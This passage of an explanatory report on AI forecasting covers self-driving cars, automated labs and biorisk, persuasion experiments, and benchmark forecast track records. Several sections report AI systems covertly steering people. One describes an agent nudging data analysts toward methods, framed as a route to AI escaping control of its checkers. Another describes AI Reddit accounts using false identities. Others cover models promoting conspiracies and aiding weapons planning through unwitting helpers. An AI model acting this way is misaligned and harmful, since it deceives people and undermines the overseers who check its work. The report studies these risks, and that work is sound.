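In November, though, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Two months earlier, a language model had scored 96% on a graduate-level science test, but such a high score did not show that a car could handle a police roadblock.

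Both facts about Waymo can be true because crash statistics describe ordinary driving, while the freeway problem came from rare situations. The company gives more than half a million rides a week, so something that goes wrong once in a million rides happens about every two weeks. Whether people think the technology is ready depends on whether they judge it by its average performance or its worst failures.

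Waymo's cars also learned from driving rather than from exams. Physical skills like theirs depend on data, equipment and money for one job, so each may need its own forecast. Neither the trend in driving nor the trend in exam scores shows when a robot will be able to work in a kitchen or a laboratory.

Automated laboratories are a partial exception, because they turn some physical work into programming. A liquid-handling robot moves measured amounts of liquid between fixed positions and doesn't need to recognize unfamiliar objects or recover from spills. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can use such equipment, along with software for analyzing and designing DNA. It compared eight leading models with human experts, who contributed 175 hours of work, and checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory. The agents matched or exceeded the experts.

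For work that automated laboratories can do, AI's progress may follow the trend in software more closely than the trend in robotics. If so, a forecaster who waits for robots with humanlike hands would be too late. Somebody still has to stock the machines, repair them and decide which experiment to run. On that last task, the best agents in LabBench met only two fifths of the criteria. Owners of automated laboratories can also slow misuse by controlling who uses them, even when the skill exists.

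### Whether harm has to wait for robots

An AI system that can't do physical work itself might guide somebody who already wants to cause harm, or hire workers who don't know the purpose of their task. The research review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a related distinction between the safety of laboratory equipment and protection against biological misuse. A physical safety lock that keeps a robot from injuring somebody can't stop a model from giving dangerous information to a person who then does the work elsewhere.

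Many people have the basic skills. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. If a plan requires only ordinary laboratory work, a forecast that assumes the danger begins only when skilled robots arrive will date it too late, possibly by many years.

Very few of those people would take part, which is a problem for this argument. A hired worker can ask questions, refuse or call the police, and every extra helper makes discovery more likely. To divide the work so that nobody understands it, an AI system would have to plan over a long period, notice mistakes from a distance and correct them through people who don't know what they are making. Novices who wanted to succeed, and could ask the models anything, mostly failed in 2025, and workers who didn't know the goal would probably do worse.

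AI could reduce the number of helpers a group needs by supplying knowledge it would otherwise have to recruit. The most important date would then be when a model can fill the gaps in one trained person's knowledge. That could happen well before a model can guide a complete beginner through the same work, and before any robot can do it alone. If so, a forecast based on Active Site's low completion rates would set the date too late for people with training.

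## Experiments on persuasion

Unlike laboratory work, which requires physical tasks, persuasion can be carried out by a model entirely through conversation. Exams can't measure whether a model has changed someone's mind, so researchers test this in experiments on people.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for the policy, and others (the control group) to talk with one about something unrelated. Then everyone rates the policy again. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the first ends at 62 and the control group at 52. The effect is 10 points, because the control group shows that ratings would have risen by two points anyway. To compare AI with people, researchers replace the chatbot with a human persuader in some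 of the chats. To see how long the effect lasts, they ask for ratings again weeks or months later.

Other studies count how many people support the policy, which can give much larger numbers. If many people's answers are just below the middle of the scale, a small average shift turns a lot of them into supporters.

### Size and training

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of model size, gave forecasters a reason to worry less. It tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults. Some participants read a short message by a model or a human researcher, while a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew with the logarithm of the model's size, so making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points, whether it started with 7 billion parameters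 (the adjustable numbers inside it) or 70 billion.

The researchers correctly called these sharply diminishing returns to model size, but that description can mislead a forecaster who thinks in years. If developers made models ten times larger every two years, the same formula would give a steady gain of 2.9 points every two years. The better argument for a plateau is that larger models did better because they more reliably wrote coherent messages that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer had a significant effect. The best models of 2024 already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so the researchers expected persuasion by written messages to reach a ceiling soon.

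That ceiling applied to single messages, and conversations were more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than single messages by the same models. The study also separated the effect of model size from the effects of training and instructions.

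| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, companies' own models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 points |

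The last row compares two versions of a model that were about the same size but differed in post-training, the training that developers do after pretraining. By the study's formula, adding 3.5 points through size alone would take about 160 times as much computing power. If developers quadrupled computing power every year, that increase would take more than three and a half years. OpenAI made that gain in under eight months, so a forecast based on size would have been about three years late.

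The open-model result is an even bigger problem for forecasts based on exam scores. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change the user's mind most, and used it to choose among the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The small model had not changed, so its exam scores would have been the same before and after.

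Changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. OpenAI's update had also lowered accuracy, by about 13 percentage points. But lying didn't seem to cause the gain in persuasion, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Errors may become more common when a model packs in as many claims as it can.

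### Debate champions and fundraisers

Until 2025, the evidence mostly showed that AI was about as persuasive as ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with experts in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

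| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for another eight hours of coaching, during which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

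The AI lost its lead and exactly tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and started almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

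The volume of claims may be only part of the explanation. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what makes AI effective at talking people out of conspiracy theories. Removing facts and reasoned counterarguments weakened the AI's effect, but halving the length of its replies and cutting its claims by about a third made no detectable difference. Perhaps a person needs one or two arguments that fit their own doubts, and extra claims add little past some point.

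The speed advantage also depends on the setting. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A real campaign could give its staff prepared paragraphs to paste, which might narrow the gap. Canvassers might also do better on a doorstep, where they usually work.

In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude raised it by 21 pence.

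Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The researchers also made a new offer of £1 and found no lasting effect on donations. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after one month.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

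Even a careful test of attitudes can be a poor guide to behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (r = 0.05).

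Of the eight strategies tested, giving facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but got the fewest signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for the best strategy. Because the strategies differed so little and every estimate was somewhat noisy, a modest correlation between the two effects would be hard to detect. The study also found that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and behavior mainly among people who did, which probably explains more of the mismatch. A forecaster interested in turnout or protests would therefore need a different test from one interested in opinion.

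### Do exam scores predict persuasion?

Two experiments from August and November 2025 come closest to a direct comparison. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned 19,145 Americans to talk with one of seven models about immigration or the minimum wage, or to a control group. They counted supporters, so their figures are not comparable with the ones above. All the models they tested against campaign advertisements were more persuasive than the advertisements.

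Grok 4 had scored 50.7% on HLE, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier, but it was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%.

Four models are far too few for a useful correlation, and Grok may be an exception. Grok 4 took part both times, so the older and newer models can each be compared with it. On the minimum wage, the other three companies' models led it by an average of 1.2 percentage points in August, and their successors led it by 4.2 in November. On immigration, the lead grew from 2.0 points to 4.8. This suggests that persuasiveness rose with general ability from one generation to the next. The evidence is weak, because the leads are uncertain and the November chatbots argued against each person's existing view, which the August ones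 didn't always do.

Instructions mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people when simply asked to persuade, the most of any combination in November, but only 11.0% when told to use information, which was close to the bottom. That difference of 9.4 points is larger than the gap between the best and worst models, even though GPT-5's exam scores were the same throughout. Claude was more persuasive when told to use information, so a tester who tried only one set of instructions could easily rank the models wrongly. Models may have little effect unless they are told to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models changed people's views when researchers told them to argue for a side, but their ordinary answers had no detectable effect.

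Even a test that resembles persuasion more than an exam does can mislead forecasters. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), o3 had to persuade a perfectly rational computer program. When it had to work out for itself what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than chance, although people could do this. But when the targets were human, o3 succeeded 66% of the time and the human persuaders 45%. Real people don't respond like the program, so a forecaster who relied on the first result would have expected persuasive AI much too late.

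Developers' choices can also make harmful persuasion harder while exam scores rise. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that several leading models could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them.

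More computing power improves both exam scores and persuasion. But much of the variation in persuasion among recent models comes from post-training and instructions that exams don't measure. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

The error in an exam-based forecast depends on the exam. The experiments against elite debaters took place around November 2025. A forecaster who expected expert-level persuasion when models reached expert level on MMLU would have predicted December 2023, almost two years before anyone had shown it. Some of that gap may be a delay in testing, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with the debaters' later 8.3, although the issues were different. A forecaster who waited for expert scores on HLE would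 still have been waiting in November 2026, at least a year too late.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Nearly all these experiments paid participants for their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group got a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another got an ordinary chatbot. The third got the ordinary chatbot, followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

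| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If the standard deviation, the typical spread of people's answers, is about 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the open conversation moved people by about 11 points, much as in the British experiments. The same kind of AI argument therefore still worked in this study when people paid attention to it.

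Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. That seems right for politics in everyday chats, but the result may depend on how often economic policy came up, and people don't ask a chatbot about it every day. A chatbot that kept raising the subject might have changed their views more, though they might also have noticed and stopped trusting it.

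Covert influence can be much stronger when a person is already relying on AI for the decision. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysts to work with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favor. The analysts didn't know this, and they chose the method it favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

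Fifty people is a small sample, and an analyst has little reason to resist persuasion when both methods are reasonable. A voter defending a political opinion is harder to persuade. But the result matters for forecasts of AI escaping human control, because the people who check an AI system's work may rely on AI to do it. The eight-week political experiment is a poor guide to that danger, and a forecast based on it would probably predict the danger too late.

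### Attention and trust outside experiments

To be persuaded, people must first receive an argument and then accept it, but most experiments measure only the second step. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included both steps and compared the costs with those of ordinary campaigning. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, they estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those costs, a campaign with a fixed budget could persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many. This advantage is useful but much smaller than the near-zero cost of running a chatbot might suggest, because reaching people still costs money.

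The 2026 US midterm elections gave a rough idea of how hard it is to get voters to talk to a chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept going for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would lead to about 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If each long conversation were as effective as the open one in the eight-week experiment, which persuaded 21 of every 100 people, the campaign would gain between 36 and 71 supporters. Even if everyone who replied were equally easy to persuade, it would gain about 360, or 0.4% of the people it texted. That many votes could decide a very close election, but only if the effect lasted until people voted.

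Tadepalli also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This evidence is weaker because advertisements aren't conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Voters also hold on to their choice of candidate more firmly than to many policy views. In an experiment before the 2024 US election, described in Smithsonian magazine, a six-minute chat moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Harris and Harris supporters a little over two points toward Trump. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

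Foreign influence campaigns have had trouble finding an audience too. In OpenAI's first report on campaigns that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, according to Tadepalli. Some of the campaigns used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But OpenAI began this series of reports in 2024, well before the models that beat the debaters, and it can only describe the campaigns it catches.

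Covert accounts can avoid the attention problem by going where people want to argue. Researchers ran 34 AI accounts for four months on a Reddit forum whose users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, adopted false identities and tailored replies to each user's likely age, gender and politics. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyzes their tactics, reports that the researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended. The experiment shows that AI can take part in political discussion for months without the public finding out, but it doesn't establish how much influence the accounts had.

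Trust may depend on what people know about a chatbot's purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. But in a British experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect. A rule requiring this disclosure would make honest campaigns somewhat less persuasive, but covert campaigns would ignore it.

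A forecast that expected mass political influence as soon as experiments showed strong results was therefore too early. By November 2026 there was still no clear case of such influence, so the size of the error could not be measured. The lag could shrink if people start routinely asking chatbots for political advice, because they would then be giving chatbots the attention that campaigns now have to buy.

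### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, alongside cyberattack, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced a version in April 2025 that left persuasion out. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including a ban on using its products to manipulate political views and safeguards to enforce it.

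Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion instead of at least keeping it in the framework's second tier, for risks that need further research. Mowshowitz had thought that including persuasion was one of the best features of the first version, since other companies' frameworks left it out.

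AI beat elite debaters about seven months after the change. Experiments since then have shown that persuasion can be measured, often to within a point or two. OpenAI's position that the harm is not irreversible is better supported, because most of the effect of one conversation fades within months, and Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo belief in a conspiracy theory. But an election can't be rerun after voters' opinions change back, and a ban on political manipulation doesn't cover an agent that sways the experts meant to check it.

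Some developers still study the problem. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticizes earlier experiments for concentrating on public policy and on people in Britain and the US, and for measuring how well persuasion works without tracking how often models use manipulative tactics. Anthropic staff took part in the experiment with data analysts, and Britain's AISI took part in the trials against debaters and canvassers. But these studies used different tasks and different people, and TakeoverBench's persuasion scores are out of date. Forecasters can find a recent science exam score for almost any model, but they have no comparable series of scores for projecting how persuasive models will become.

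## How past forecasts turned out

Since at least 2021, people in contests and surveys have predicted what AI would do by specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. Most were about benchmark scores, and forecasters were usually either nearly right or expected the scores later than they came. Fewer were about dangerous capabilities or real-world effects, and on those forecasters erred in both directions.

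### Exams and mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group created the MATH benchmark, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the top score on four benchmarks for June 30 of each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the predictions for June 30, 2022 with the results. The forecasters had expected top scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual top scores were 50.3% and about 68%. Models also did somewhat better than expected at recognizing actions in videos, and somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool them.

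The size of the error in the MATH forecast depends on a single day. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. The record until then was about 7%, so the forecast would have been slightly too high if the question had closed a day earlier. The error is clearer when measured in time. The forecasters had expected a score just above 50% in June 2025, three years after it was reached. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected it even that soon.

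The platform limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, but that wasn't the main problem. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% by 2026.

Forecasters did better after the first surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of the record scores on MATH and MMLU for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results were well within the expected range. The MATH record, 69.6%, was slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast, and the MMLU record was somewhat above the median forecast for that benchmark. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

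Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong prediction records). The table shows the probabilities they gave to outcomes that later occurred, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
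|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants didn't underestimate technological progress in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

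Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those about climate and weapons, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than most individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule either. This is some evidence for extrapolation, although the rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Participants' accuracy on these questions in the tournament also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, so someone's success at predicting benchmark scores is little help in judging their forecast of a catastrophe.

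### A survey of scores, risk levels and revenue

Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analyzed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Many already expected rapid progress, with half predicting that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

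The survey had five questions about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1.

| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Under a month late |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Up to nine months early |
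| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | Six months late |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Three months late |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Under a month late |

The last column estimates when models passed the forecast score, assuming that scores rose smoothly during the year (along an S-curve for scores measured as percentages). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified uses a 97% score that a model had reached by September 2026. These errors are much smaller than the three-year error in Steinhardt's contest, partly because nobody was forecasting more than a year ahead.

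The largest error was on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and suggests two causes. Some respondents pointed to the puzzles' difficulty but didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the attention they would bring, so these respondents were forecasting companies' openness as well as the models' ability.

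Epoch AI found the result on SWE-bench Verified puzzling, because scores usually rise quickly at that stage. It doubted that faulty questions had kept scores near 80%, since other analyses had found faults in only 5% to 10% of the questions. But OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling near 84% for a model that hadn't memorized the fixes, so the forecasters may have judged the models' abilities correctly but overestimated the highest score the test allowed.

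Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that people who expect human-level AI much later don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks, and may instead think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. Its example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Two people can therefore agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades on when AI will do the corresponding work, so contests about scores can't settle that disagreement.

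The survey also asked about dangers, using the risk levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Risk | Rise in risk level | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category |

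A 30% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. One way to judge several such forecasts together is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. For the three questions with an answer, it is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but there is no sign in them that the respondents could forecast dangers as well as they forecast most of the benchmarks.

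The risk level a company assigns to its models is also a weak check on forecasts, because the company decides when the level changes and can rewrite the definitions or drop a category. It may raise the level as a precaution, as OpenAI did for biological risk in July 2025.

Epoch AI thinks that the respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts make weapons, and that GPT-5.2 seems to have met OpenAI's standard for high risk. But in Active Site's laboratory trial that summer, novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than novices without it. Respondents who gave a 30% chance may have judged the models' practical value correctly but misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be.

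Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, which doesn't depend on a company's judgment in the same way. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but even from Epoch AI's corrected figure of $6.4 billion, revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year. At a steady growth rate, it would have passed $16 billion in about seven months, five months earlier than forecast. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

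### Late on the virology test, early in the laboratory

Biology provides the clearest contrast between the two kinds of forecast. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most thought this would happen after 2030. The study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the forecasts were therefore at least about five years late. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety did not publish the test until that April, so the respondents had no public series of scores to extend.

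In the same study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. After o3 matched the team, the institute surveyed another panel of superforecasters and biology experts about the risk of almost the same kind of event in 2028. Parry and colleagues report that the median answer was again 0.3%.

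Better safeguards could explain part of the difference. In a related scenario, the first panel thought protecting models against misuse and screening orders for synthetic DNA would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The two panels may also have had different views to begin with. But the comparison suggests that forecasters overestimate how much a test result will worry them.

Before Active Site's results came out, the second panel also predicted how many novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

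| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but gave the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the differences between them could also be due to chance.

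These forecasts were too early. After seeing the results, the panel expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If that is right, the success rate will not reach 27% until more than five years after the original forecast. But the panel may have overcorrected, since better advice alone might have doubled the 2025 success rate.

In the earlier formula, the benchmark date T′ was about five years too late, and the lag L′ between the test and practical help for novices was too short. Someone who expected AI to match the virologists in 2031 and to be useful to novices soon afterwards could still be right about the novices, because the two large errors would cancel.

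### AI 2027 and the gaps after a benchmark

Some forecasters try to estimate directly how far real-world capability lags behind benchmark performance. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could automate its own development during 2027. For one of the methods behind the scenario, "benchmarks and gaps", the forecasters first estimate when models will saturate RE-Bench. They then list the ways in which real AI research is harder than the benchmark, estimate how long models will need to close each gap, and add those times to the saturation date.

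RE-Bench suits this approach because its limits are easy to identify. Epoch AI notes that its tasks are tidy, give useful feedback, and rarely involve several jobs at once, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code. The table illustrates the method with invented numbers.

| Step | Added time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Models saturate RE-Bench | | July 2026 |
| They can handle much longer projects | 12 months | July 2027 |
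| They can work in very large bodies of code | 3 months | October 2027 |
| They can work with slow or unclear feedback | 6 months | April 2028 |
| They can manage several projects at once | 2 months | June 2028 |

This method is better than treating the saturation date as the date when AI can do the real work. But forecasters have to rely heavily on judgment, because no benchmark trend shows how long the gaps will take to close. Halving every gap in the example moves the date to June 2027, and doubling every gap moves it to May 2030. Each estimate must also count only the extra time needed after the earlier gaps have closed. If all four gaps closed in parallel and the longest took 12 months, the date would be July 2027, 11 months earlier than the forecast in the table.

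In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. On average, the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
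| A valuation of $500 billion for a leading AI company | June 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |

The SWE-bench forecast was between 6 and 15 months early. Time horizons for coding are harder to judge because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph.

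At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and January 2027 would become 32, and the events it describes for 2027 would begin in December of that year. At 75%, they would begin in August. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so this delay should not be treated as a failed prediction of 2027.

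A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% average was misleading because it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which the forecasters had gotten nearly right. The actual boost that AI gave to software research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, so the forecast of that effect was far too early. The forecasters' side pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is evidence that AI is useful, but customers can pay for AI that does nothing to speed up research.

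### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The forecasters had already moved away from relying on time horizons alone. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. They therefore added methods based on revenue and on coding uplift, meaning how much faster programmers work with AI. For uplift, they extrapolate the amount by which the speed multiplier exceeds 1. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that amount is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, so programmers would work five times as fast.

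Kokotajlo's forecasts show how quickly expectations changed. An "automated coder" is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher," is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The April forecast is from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

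| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The November change came mostly from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If progress there is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the acceleration due to AI is

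1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that an AI speedup of 1.7 puts Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. If METR's estimate is right, the forecasters had overcorrected, and their August forecasts clearly predicted this speedup too late.

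They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
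| Keep only simulated futures with an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

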